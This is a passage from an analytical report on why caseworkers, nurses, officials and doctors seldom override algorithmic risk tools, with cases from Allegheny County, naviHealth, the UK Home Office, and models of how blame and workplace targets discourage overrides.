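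The only rate in the summary comes from a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory decisions to investigate, which then applied to scores of 18 or higher. That share is too large to attribute to a few unusual supervisors. The county presents the figure as a sign that staff were sceptical of the tool, and cites the researchers' theory that screeners were reluctant to trust the scores partly because they did not know why the tool rated certain cases as high risk.

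Still, it is hard to judge from this figure how much the default influences decisions without knowing what the county did before. According to the summary, screeners dismissed one in four of the highest-risk calls before the tool existed. If the calls in both figures are comparable, supervisors facing a default dismissed roughly the same share of the riskiest-looking calls as screeners had without a score, and the default would have changed very little at first. However, the calls may not be comparable, and later data suggest otherwise. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose work the county also summarises, found that the county investigated a larger share of high-scoring calls after introducing the tool.

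The county's figure also describes supervisors, who are better placed to override a default than the screeners who answer the calls. Some screeners described pressure to follow the tool in interviews with other researchers. A high override rate among supervisors is consistent with those accounts, because it does not measure how often screeners kept doubts from their supervisors.

Once the county decides to investigate, it limits the score's influence by hiding it from the investigator and any later caseworker. A family with a score of 19 may get an unnecessary visit, but the investigator has to judge the home without knowing the score. In Spain, police send the risk score to prosecutors and judges. Even if staff in both places deferred to the software equally often, a mistaken score could affect more decisions in Spain.

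### The same rate from different workforces

Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases and staff recognise half of those errors. If they override the tool in all ten cases, the override rate is 10%. At a rate of 5%, they would leave half of the recognised errors uncorrected, and at 0.6%, close to the early Polish figure, they would leave 94% uncorrected.

More generally, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong outputs that staff recognise, and *a* the share of recognised errors that they act on. Staff also override some correct outputs by mistake, so let *m* be the share of correct outputs that they override. The override rate is then

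*O* = *era* + (1 − *e*)*m*.

Agencies usually know only their override rate, *O*. The other four quantities can vary widely without changing it, as in these four invented agencies. Counts are per 100 outputs.

| What happens at the agency | Wrong outputs | Errors staff recognise | Errors staff correct | Correct outputs staff override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is accurate and staff catch its errors | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
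| Staff miss most errors | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Staff recognise errors but let half of them stand | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Staff override only correct outputs | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5% |

When staff override 5% of a tool's outputs, a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell which of four situations her agency is in. The tool may be accurate, in which case staff accept its outputs because they agree with them, and nothing needs fixing. Staff may miss 15 errors in every 100 outputs, perhaps because they trust the tool over their own judgement or have no time to check it. They may recognise ten errors in every 100 outputs but correct only five, complying against their judgement in the other five cases. Or they may override only correct outputs, in which case the agency would be better off if they never overrode the tool.

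Careful officers who checked every case would still keep the score most of the time if it were usually right. The Spanish figure is therefore not enough to support Eticas's conclusion that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and are letting the system decide for them, though that may be true.

When a system's output is a level of risk, it is hard to tell which outputs are wrong. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 14% of the women whom VioGén put at low risk later reported further harm. Some of those scores may still have been correct, because a low risk is still a risk. An officer who raised the level for one of the other 86% was not necessarily mistaken, since the extra protection may have prevented an attack.

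An override rate can still make some explanations unlikely. If Polish counsellors recognised half of the software's errors and corrected every one they recognised, a rate of 0.58% would mean that the software was right in nearly 99 cases out of 100. That is hard to believe of a system that relied on five-minute interviews. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that, at most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, and warned that this could lead to the wrong profile. It is much more likely that counsellors missed most of the errors, noticed them and let them stand, or corrected them by adjusting the answers, which would not count as an override. The rate cannot show how much each of these contributed.

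### Why the three systems do not compare

Spanish officers are allowed to raise a score but not to lower it, so their override rate may make them look more deferential than they are. Suppose again that the software is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, with half of the errors too low and half too high, and that officers recognise half of each kind. They would recognise ten errors but could correct only the five scores that were too low. Even if they raised all five, their acceptance rate would be 95%. They would accept the other five scores because they had no right to lower them, not because they feared a supervisor.

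The denominators also differ. The Spanish and Polish figures cover all scores and profiles, including cases nobody would dispute, whereas the Allegheny figure covers only calls at the top of the scale. If 20 of every 100 calls carried the high-risk default, and supervisors overrode five of those defaults and no other recommendations, the county could accurately report an override rate of either 25% of high-risk defaults or 5% of all calls.

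Overrides also affect workload differently in each place. A Spanish officer who raises a woman's risk level may commit colleagues to patrols they have no time for, while a supervisor in Allegheny who dismisses a high-risk call saves the county an investigation. Heavy workloads would therefore push the Spanish override rate down and the Allegheny rate up, even if staff in both places were equally willing to contradict the software.

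## How do managers make disagreement costly?

Managers can discourage staff from overriding a system without forbidding it. They can count overrides, set targets that become harder to meet with each one, or require extra work from anyone who disagrees with the system. Staff can still override it but learn to do so sparingly. Interviews or internal documents give some idea of how this works at Allegheny County's child welfare office, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, and the UK Home Office.

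### Counting overrides in Allegheny County

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors who used a county's risk score, which had been in place for about five years. Staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the default of investigating high-scoring calls. The staff did not know whether the team had an acceptable number in mind, but they felt that in some months they had exceeded an unstated limit.

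Some screeners and supervisors said they therefore sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. One described a typical case in which the family's history raises the score, but the new allegation is minor and nobody sees a safety concern. The screener asks whether she really has to send the case for investigation, and her colleague helps her think it through because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

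This is better evidence that staff comply against their own judgement than the Polish counsellors' general criticism of profiling, because the Allegheny staff described a kind of case in which they thought the score was wrong, said they sometimes followed it anyway, and explained why. The researchers did not interview the analytics team, so we know what staff believed about the team but not what it intended, and there may never have been a limit. The researchers also did not count how often staff followed a score they thought was wrong.

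If there was no limit, the county might have done better to say so. A supervisor who knows that managers are comfortable with a 25% override rate can override one default in ten without worrying. If she has no number to go by, any override might get her noticed.

The pressure also affected caseworkers. They sometimes complained to one supervisor about investigations she had ordered against her own judgement. She found it hard to explain herself because the score was the real reason for the visits, and the county hides it from caseworkers.

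Staff may not always notice how much the score affects them. One screener said that it had never caused her to change a recommendation, yet the researchers saw her switch from dismissing a call to investigating it after a high score came up. "I have to recommend it," she explained. She didn't have to, because the score was below the level at which the default applied. The score may have persuaded her, but her words suggest that she felt obliged to follow it. The researchers saw screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, so they could not tell how common such reversals were. Still, the episode suggests that interviews can understate the tool's influence. The monthly count would also have missed this reversal, because there was no default to override.

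### Reasons that nobody seemed to want

A supervisor who overrode the high-risk default had to type an explanation. The tool's designers meant this to slow people down and make them reflect. Staff found writing explanations tedious, and Kawakami and colleagues think some accepted high scores partly to avoid it.

The explanations were also supposed to tell the county where the tool might be going wrong. Staff said they usually received no acknowledgement, and that any reply tended to explain why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one said. Some stopped sending feedback. Staff also said they now had fewer critical discussions about the tool with one another, and believed they disagreed with it less often than before. If they were right, supervisors may have been overriding a smaller share of the high-risk defaults when the researchers visited than the roughly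 one quarter found in 2018.

Staff also found it hard to argue well against the score. The county published documents about the tool online but told its staff little about how it worked, because designers and administrators feared that staff would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead, betting on what a score would be or running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

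They worked out a good deal this way, but they also got some things wrong. Some believed that claiming public assistance raised a family's score, although the model had not used welfare records since November 2018. Some thought that every additional person in a report raised the score, when additional children lowered it. A supervisor who overrode a score of 19 because she thought it penalised a mother for being on benefits would have been mistaken, and the analytics team would have been right to correct her. But she would have made the mistake partly because her employer would not tell her what went into the score.

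The county's fear of manipulation had some basis. One worker believed that the type of allegation affected the score and was wary of overstating allegations in case that raised the score unfairly. Polish counsellors chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. Secrecy did not stop Allegheny's staff from experimenting with the inputs, and it left many of them distrustful of the tool.

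### A limit in days at naviHealth

Managers at naviHealth put the limit in writing, whereas staff in Allegheny had to guess where it was. The company, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages care for Medicare Advantage patients after they leave hospital. Medicare Advantage plans, which are naviHealth's clients, are the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The company's software, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million earlier patients and predicts how long she will need to stay in a nursing home. Case managers, typically nurses or therapists, follow her progress and can press for a longer stay, but only a company doctor can decide to stop paying.

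In articles for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) report from internal documents that case managers were told to keep stays within 3% of the software's prediction in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The limit applied to all of a case manager's patients together. Under the 1% limit, if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

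One case manager the reporters visited had 27 patients. If the software gave each of them 17 days, or 459 in total, a 3% margin would allow her nearly 14 extra days to share among them, and a 1% margin fewer than five. Under the 1% target for 2023, she would miss the target if she kept one patient for an extra week, unless others left early. The consequences of an override would therefore depend on how many she had already made. She might follow the software even when she was sure that a patient needed more time, to save her remaining days for someone sicker.

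If the predictions are right on average, patients who recover quickly should make up for those who recover slowly across a company's many thousands of patients, but not reliably across one case manager's 27. Suppose individual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 42 days, or 9% of the predicted total. The case manager would miss a 1% target about 46% of the time through bad luck, even if every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary.

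The target may have tightened less than it seems. The 2023 version included patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, whose short stays would have made it somewhat easier for case managers to meet. The 2022 document did not mention such patients, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable.

The documents are good evidence that the 1% target existed and that managers tracked it. A presentation to staff included monthly results against the target. The evidence that staff risked discipline or dismissal for missing it comes from former employees. One, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and also for filing paperwork late. The reporters interviewed three former employees for the article about the targets and five for an earlier one, and people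 with a grievance may be more willing to talk to journalists.

Still, their accounts bear directly on whether the employer's backing matters. Several said the software itself was helpful and the problem was how managers applied it. They said they had more freedom to depart from its predictions before UnitedHealth bought the company. Afterwards, managers questioned staff who tried to extend stays, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. Comparing the same tool before and after management became more demanding comes close to isolating the employer's influence. But naviHealth also hired many more clinical staff and standardised their training at that time, and the articles don't report how often staff departed from the predictions in either period.

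Managers also prepared staff to defend the software against outsiders. If a nurse at a nursing home argued that a patient could not safely leave, a training document told case managers to reply that the prediction came from similar patients around the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The question is fair if the nurse has a real chance to answer it, but a case manager convinced by the answer would still have had to fit the extra days into her target.

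The company also limited staff's formal authority over some patients' cases. Until November 2023, clinicians who reviewed requests for rehabilitation could not approve it for most permanent nursing home residents and had to send those cases to a doctor. Managers then told them to use more discretion. The company said an internal review had found that frontline staff could handle more of these cases. The length-of-stay target, by contrast, let case managers argue for longer stays but made it risky to do so often.

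### UnitedHealth's denial and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson also said that supervisors would look into why a case manager missed the target, and would not apply it to an individual patient's care. In these statements, the company does not deny that the target existed, but it disagrees with former employees about how supervisors used it.

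UnitedHealth Group gives a fuller defence in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing that calls case managers "care coordinators". The company says that coordinators may approve care but not deny it, and that the doctors who can deny it do not rely on nH Predict. It therefore argues that the measures it used to judge coordinators are irrelevant to the case.

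That does not follow if the question is whether staff felt free to override the software. On the company's own account, a coordinator can approve a longer stay than the software predicted without asking anyone. If a target discourages her, she will refer the patient to a doctor, who may refuse. Even if the doctor never looks at the prediction, the target will have reduced the number of overrides. (Former employees described less freedom than this, and said that doctors turned down most of their requests for extensions.)

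The filing comes from a lawsuit that patients and their families brought in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage that patients were entitled to. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) cites STAT's reporting, so it does not independently confirm the findings it repeats. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions.

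The lawsuit may produce better evidence about the pressure on staff. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, a magistrate judge rejected the argument that coordinators' records were irrelevant and told the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, about the performance reviews, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. These could show whether managers punished people for missing the target, and whether their treatment of staff changed after the company adopted the software. The judge left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

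In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Both dates may slip because the judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's record of a hearing on 1 September. The court has not yet ruled on whether the company used the software as the plaintiffs allege.

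### Explaining a rejection at the Home Office

Managers can also discourage overrides without threatening anyone. The Home Office, which runs the UK's immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should take up and what action to consider. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the tool's recommendations concern decisions such as whether to detain or remove people without immigration status. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

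The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining the tool's training materials through freedom of information requests. Its report, *Automating the hostile environment*, states that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. If an explanation takes three minutes, an official who doubts ten recommendations in a day would need half an hour to reject them all. A backlog could lead her to accept them instead, even if she doesn't fear her manager.

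Privacy International also objects that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It thinks this further encourages them to accept, but it could instead lead cautious officials to reject, since that gives them more time to change their minds. The stronger objection is that officials who accept a recommendation by mistake have less time to correct it.

The Home Office described the tool differently during a dispute over how much of this material it had to release. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that there were "no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It added that accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action, because an official must still enter the action in a separate casework system.

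Unlike naviHealth, the Home Office has no targets, but it could still make rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting one, which is Privacy International's point. The separate casework system is more relevant to that point. If an official who accepts a recommendation then has to enter the action in that system by hand, accepting may take as long as typing an explanation for a rejection. Whether the tool favours acceptance therefore depends on the whole task, not just the requirement to explain rejections.

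The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, accepted the Home Office's description of the tool when it ruled that the department could keep parts of the manuals secret. It was not deciding whether the design made officials too ready to accept the tool's output.

Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office in August 2025 about two Home Office tools, IPIC and one that makes recommendations about GPS tracking for people on immigration bail. In its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), the group argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance encourage officials to accept the tools' recommendations with little scrutiny. It also argues that some of these decisions may in effect be fully automated, which UK law restricts, and it asked the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in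 this way. Computer Weekly reported that the regulator was investigating. The group's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), lists no decision.

The training materials reliably show what the software requires, but not how officials respond to it. *Automating the hostile environment* gives no acceptance rate and no interviews with caseworkers. The Allegheny interviews make the group's concern more plausible, because staff there had to explain themselves only when they disagreed, and found it a burden. The Home Office could test this fairly easily by dropping the requirement for a random half of its officials and comparing how often each half rejected a recommendation.

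### The managers' case

Managers have good reasons to look closely at overrides. Some staff depart from an output because of a hunch, a misunderstanding or a concern unrelated to the case. One Allegheny supervisor dismissed a call with a score of 13 because she did not want to burden the caseworkers. The default did not apply at that score, so the analytics team did not count such decisions as overrides, but a manager responsible for children's safety would want to know about it. At naviHealth, one former coordinator supported the use of the software because it helped patients get home sooner, where most want to be and run less risk of infection. Nursing homes have long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary. A case manager who always gave in to them would waste money and might harm patients.

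A simple model shows what managers can gain by making overrides more costly, and what they risk. Suppose that an employee departs from an output when

*pV* > *c* + *s*,

where *p* is the probability, in her view, that the output is wrong, *V* is how much it matters to her to correct a wrong one, *c* is the effort of overriding, and *s* is the trouble she expects from her managers. If *V* is 10 and the two costs add up to 2, she will act on any doubt above 20%. If managers raise the costs to 6, she will act only when she is more than 60% sure. They will have discouraged her weaker doubts and kept the stronger ones, which is what they should want if staff often override correct outputs.

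However, *V* is how much the correction matters to the employee, not to the patient or the family. An official who will never learn what happened to a migrant may care less about a mistake than its consequences deserve. If *V* is only 5 for her and the costs are still 6, the same measure that makes another employee more careful will stop her from overriding the output even when she is certain that it is wrong.

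Managers could reduce this risk by judging the reasons for overrides instead of counting the overrides. naviHealth's spokesperson said that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed the target, but former employees said that supervisors cared mainly about the number. Allegheny required written reasons, which made a proper review possible, but staff felt that the replies mostly defended the score.

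Requiring reasons only from people who disagree also limits how much reflection the rule can prompt. It may make a supervisor think twice before she dismisses a call with a score of 19. But if the 19 is wrong and she accepts it without opening the file, she doesn't have to give a reason, and the analytics team won't count her decision at its monthly meeting.

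## Who is blamed when an override goes wrong?

A supervisor who closes a case and leaves a child in danger will have to explain herself whatever the family's score was, but she will have more to explain if the score was 19 than if it was 6. If she expects this, she may investigate a family that scored 19 even though she thinks the score is probably wrong.

Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model this idea mathematically as "recommendation-dependent preferences." A recommendation carries information, so it can change what a person believes about a case. In their model, it also changes how much she stands to lose by being wrong.

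McLaughlin and Spiess trace the extra loss partly to institutions. A bad outcome can trigger an audit, and a decision that went against a recommendation then looks worse than one that followed it. A doctor whose patient is harmed may have to show that she kept to accepted practice. A manager who hired someone unsuitable can explain the choice more easily if the pre-employment test was favourable. Evaluators who review judges' written opinions should ignore how a case turned out, but they usually know, and this may affect their view of the reasoning. McLaughlin and Spiess offer these as reasons to expect the effect and do not measure it.

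### How sure does she have to be?

A simplified illustration shows how extra blame changes a decision. Suppose that following a wrong output costs an employee *L*, and that overriding a correct one costs her *L* + *D*, where *D* is the extra blame for having gone against the system. Overriding also takes effort *c*, such as typing out a reason. If she thinks the output is wrong with probability *p*, she expects to lose *pL* by following it and (1 − *p*)(*L* + *D*) + *c* by overriding it. She overrides only if

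*p* > (*L* + *D* + *c*) / (2*L* + *D*).

Suppose *L* is 1 and *c* is 0. With no extra blame (*D* = 0), a caseworker overrides the score whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If *D* is 1, she has to be more than two-thirds sure that it is wrong, and if *D* is 3, more than four-fifths sure. A caseworker who is 70% sure would override the score when *D* is 1 but follow it when *D* is 3, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

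However large *D* becomes, it cannot by itself deter someone who is certain, because she does not expect to be wrong. But she has to make the effort *c* even when she is right, so once *c* is as large as *L*, she will never override. McLaughlin and Spiess reach the same result in an extension of their model, where any departure from a recommendation carries a penalty regardless of the outcome. naviHealth's length-of-stay target worked the same way, because an extra week counted against a case manager even if the patient clearly needed it.

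The employer also loses when staff face an extra penalty for mistakes made against a recommendation. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, a person and a machine each see a different number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the case turns out badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The machine recommends caution if its number is above one half, and otherwise recommends taking the risk. If both kinds of mistake carry a penalty of 1, the person makes 25 mistakes in 100 cases on her own and 12.5 with the machine's help. An extra penalty of 1 for a mistake against the recommendation raises the figure to about 14, and an extra penalty of 3 raises it to 17. If the extra penalty is so large that she always obeys, she makes 25 mistakes, as many as she would without the machine. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that people can do worse with a recommendation than without one, for example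 when they know much more about the case than the machine does.

Their remedy is for the system to withhold its recommendation when the person is likely to know better. They prove that some way of withholding recommendations will always make the person and the system together perform at least as well as either alone, provided nobody blames the person more for a mistake made when the system gave no recommendation.

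An employee might behave the same way even if the employer never penalized a failed override. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, produces the same mathematics if people treat the recommendation as their reference point. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would act as though *D* were equal to *L*. To show that the institution was responsible, a researcher would need to change what happens after a failed override, such as who reviews it, and see whether staff became more willing to override.

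### Erring on the safe side

The two kinds of mistaken override rarely attract the same blame. If a child welfare supervisor dismisses a call with a high score and a parent then injures the child, there may be an inquiry and newspaper coverage. If she sends an investigator to a family with a low score and the children are fine, the family has had a distressing visit, but her managers may never ask her to explain the decision.

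Suppose *D* is 3 when she closes a case against a high score and 0 when she investigates against a low one. With the other values as before, she must be more than 80% sure that a high score is wrong before she overrides it, but only more than 50% sure for a low score. Even if the software's scores are too high as often as they are too low, she will correct more of the ones that are too low, and the agency will investigate more families than it should.

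A judge setting bail is in a similar position. If she releases a man the software rated high risk and he attacks someone, everybody can see the mistake, but if she jails a man it rated low risk, nobody will find out that he would have stayed out of trouble. McLaughlin and Spiess make this point about judges and add that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit.

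A lenient recommendation might also protect a judge from blame for releasing a defendant the judge wanted to release anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study in which Alex Albright isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how much risk judges would accept. Professional habits also matter. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in 2019 that judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants, and suggested this was because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

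Supervisors in Allegheny County overrode about a quarter of the defaults to investigate, although the prediction is that fear of blame should discourage this kind of override most. They may have had good evidence that those families were safe, or they may have been trying to spare overworked investigators. It would be more informative to compare how sure supervisors were when they overrode the high-risk default with how sure they were when they overrode the low-risk one.

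### Smaller bonuses for better decisions

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam tested in a laboratory experiment whether managers penalise overrides. Decision-makers received a recommendation from an AI model and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. In some versions the managers could see all of the recommendations, and in others only one or none.

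According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the advice, even when doing so led to a better decision and a better result. In the blog post *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, which quotes the researchers, Gaskell adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override that ended badly.

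The extra penalty when an override ends badly corresponds to *D* in the illustration. The penalty when it ends well is more troubling because, like *c*, it applies even when the employee is right. If the loss of bonus was large enough, an employee who expected both penalties would have reason to follow advice she was certain was wrong. Neither ResponseSource nor Gaskell gives the size of the cuts, so it is hard to say how strong a doubt they would keep her from acting on.

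It seems perverse to pay people less for doing better. One possible reason is that a manager often cannot see what the employee knew. She sees that the employee overrode the software, and she may put the good result down to luck. The researchers therefore recommend giving managers ways to evaluate the reasons for an override, and basing rewards on the quality of the decision as well as its outcome. Gaskell also suggests that managers may defer to the machine to avoid blame themselves. If so, a manager who fears her own superiors has a reason to discourage her staff from doing anything she might have to defend.

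The press release overstates the results when it says they clearly show over-reliance on AI in many organisations. An experiment with invented tasks can show that managers are inclined to punish overrides, but not how many employers allow them to do so. The result also complicates the case for institutional authority. The researchers supplied the AI, so the managers had no contract to justify or public promises to keep, yet they still penalised people for overriding it. An employer that has spent millions on a system might punish overrides more severely, but managers' inclination to punish them does not seem to depend on their employer having bought the system.

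### What jurors think of doctors who reject advice

Doctors also have to consider what a court might think. In American malpractice cases, juries usually decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. In some versions of the story, the system recommended the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks, and in others it recommended an unorthodox 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have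 made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on the opinions of medical experts appointed by the court. The table gives the average ratings in both studies. Higher numbers mean that participants thought the decision was more reasonable.

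| Dose the doctor gave | Response to the AI | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overrode it | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unorthodox | Followed it | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unorthodox | Overrode it | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Both teams focus on whether the doctor accepted or rejected a given recommendation. That comparison mixes the effect of overriding with the effect of the dose, because a doctor who rejects the standard dose also gives an unorthodox one. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of overriding better. Their patients came to the same harm, and only the AI's recommendation differed. In 2020, US adults rated the doctor who gave the standard dose 1.22 points lower if the AI had recommended the unorthodox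 dose. The gap was also 1.22 points between doctors who gave the unorthodox dose against the AI's recommendation and those who gave it with the AI's support.

Tobia and colleagues found that a doctor who received unusual advice from an AI did not reduce her legal risk by rejecting it and giving the standard dose. She gained some credit for standard treatment but lost at least as much for ignoring the system. Many lawyers had expected otherwise. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that doctors might increase their legal risk by following such advice, because the law favours standard care.

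By 2023 the penalty among US adults had shrunk to 0.42 points for either dose. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as the technology became more common, but it seems to have weakened over those three years. Some of the change could come from differences in how the two teams recruited and screened participants. Among German adults the penalty was 0.30 points for the standard dose and too small to distinguish from zero for the unorthodox one. German doctors clearly penalized a colleague only for giving an unorthodox dose when the AI had recommended the standard one.

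These penalties are also modest in absolute terms. The average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only when the doctor in the 2020 study rejected the standard dose. In every other group, people on average leaned towards calling the doctor's decision reasonable, even though she had overridden the hospital's system and harmed the patient.

### The scan that the software had flagged

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that asked participants for something closer to a jury's verdict than a rating. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. In the version about a brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had detected the bleed. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, reports that half did when the AI had missed it too.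 That share fell to a third when participants also learned the system's error rates.

Bernstein warned that the same miss could be worse for a radiologist if the AI had found what she missed than if she had used no AI at all. A radiologist who worries about this has a reason to go along with any flag she is unsure about. If the flag is false, the patient may have another scan, which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

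A later experiment by the same group suggests that the hospital can change how much blame an override attracts. All the mock jurors read that the AI had flagged the scan and that the radiologist had wrongly concluded there was no bleed. In one version, she read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, she read it on her own first, then again after seeing the result. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

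The researchers did not test why the second reading helped. Jurors may have taken it as a sign that she was careful, or as proof that she had formed her own opinion before rejecting the AI's output. Either way, a hospital usually decides how its radiologists read scans, so it could reduce *D* without changing the software, though it would have to pay for the extra reading time. AJMC (2026) notes that the study cannot predict what happens in real trials, and that reading twice might not protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

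Overriding the software can lower a doctor's legal risk even if jurors blame her more for harm that follows an override. In every story in these experiments the patient has already been harmed, whereas a doctor deciding what to do can still prevent harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that her legal risk depends on the chance of harm as well as on how jurors would react to it. Suppose she thinks the chance of harm is 10% if she follows the advice and 5% if she overrides it. Suppose also that every injured patient sues, and that juries find against half of the doctors who followed the advice and 73% of those who overrode it. Her chance of losing a case is then 5% if she follows the advice and about 3.7% if she overrides it. The extra blame matters most when she is unsure, because overriding would then do less to lower the chance of harm.

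Few doctors will make this calculation. Tacconelli and colleagues think that malpractice norms reach doctors mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and the way insurers and institutions manage risk. If a hospital's legal department tells staff to record every disagreement with the AI, they could come to fear overriding it even if they know nothing about juries. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is also likely to influence the institutions that introduce these tools, so the hospital has its own interests here.

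None of the experiments varied who had chosen the system. Tobia and colleagues and Tacconelli and colleagues both described the AI as one the hospital already used routinely. A researcher could tell half of the participants that the doctor had downloaded it herself. If those participants blamed her less for ignoring her own app than the others did for ignoring the hospital's system, that would be evidence that institutional adoption itself makes an override riskier for the doctor.

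### Can the software take the blame?

Staff may also follow a doubtful output because they expect people to put some of the blame on the software if it is wrong. This has the same effect on their decision as extra blame for overriding. In the earlier illustration, suppose that *D* and *c* are 0, but that following a wrong output is only half as bad for the employee as overriding a correct one, because people blame the software for the rest. She would then need to be more than two-thirds sure that the output was wrong to override it, just as if *D* were 1.

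There is some evidence that machines provide such cover. Adensamer and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), which suggests that people can shift the blame for a bad result more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than when they delegate it to another person. The "AI employee" label had a similar effect on some managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues.

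The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Another is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, after the autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who had little practice in flying the plane manually at that altitude.

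A caseworker who has four minutes for each family and cannot see how the software calculates its scores could easily become a crumple zone. If she accepts a low score and the child is hurt, the agency can point out that the software only advises and she made the decision.

In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist imagined a colleague who trusted the machine and whose patient then killed themselves, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Doctors in the study also worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the software, and were divided over whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation.

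People who expect blame whatever they do should be more willing to override. If *L* and *D* are both 1, an employee must be 67% sure that an output is wrong before overriding it. If *L* rises to 4 because she expects severe blame for any mistake, and *D* stays at 1, she needs to be only 56% sure. The difference in blame between following and overriding discourages overrides, and this difference matters less when she expects severe blame either way. If Elish is right, staff who understand their position have less reason to follow the software to avoid blame than the laboratory results suggest.

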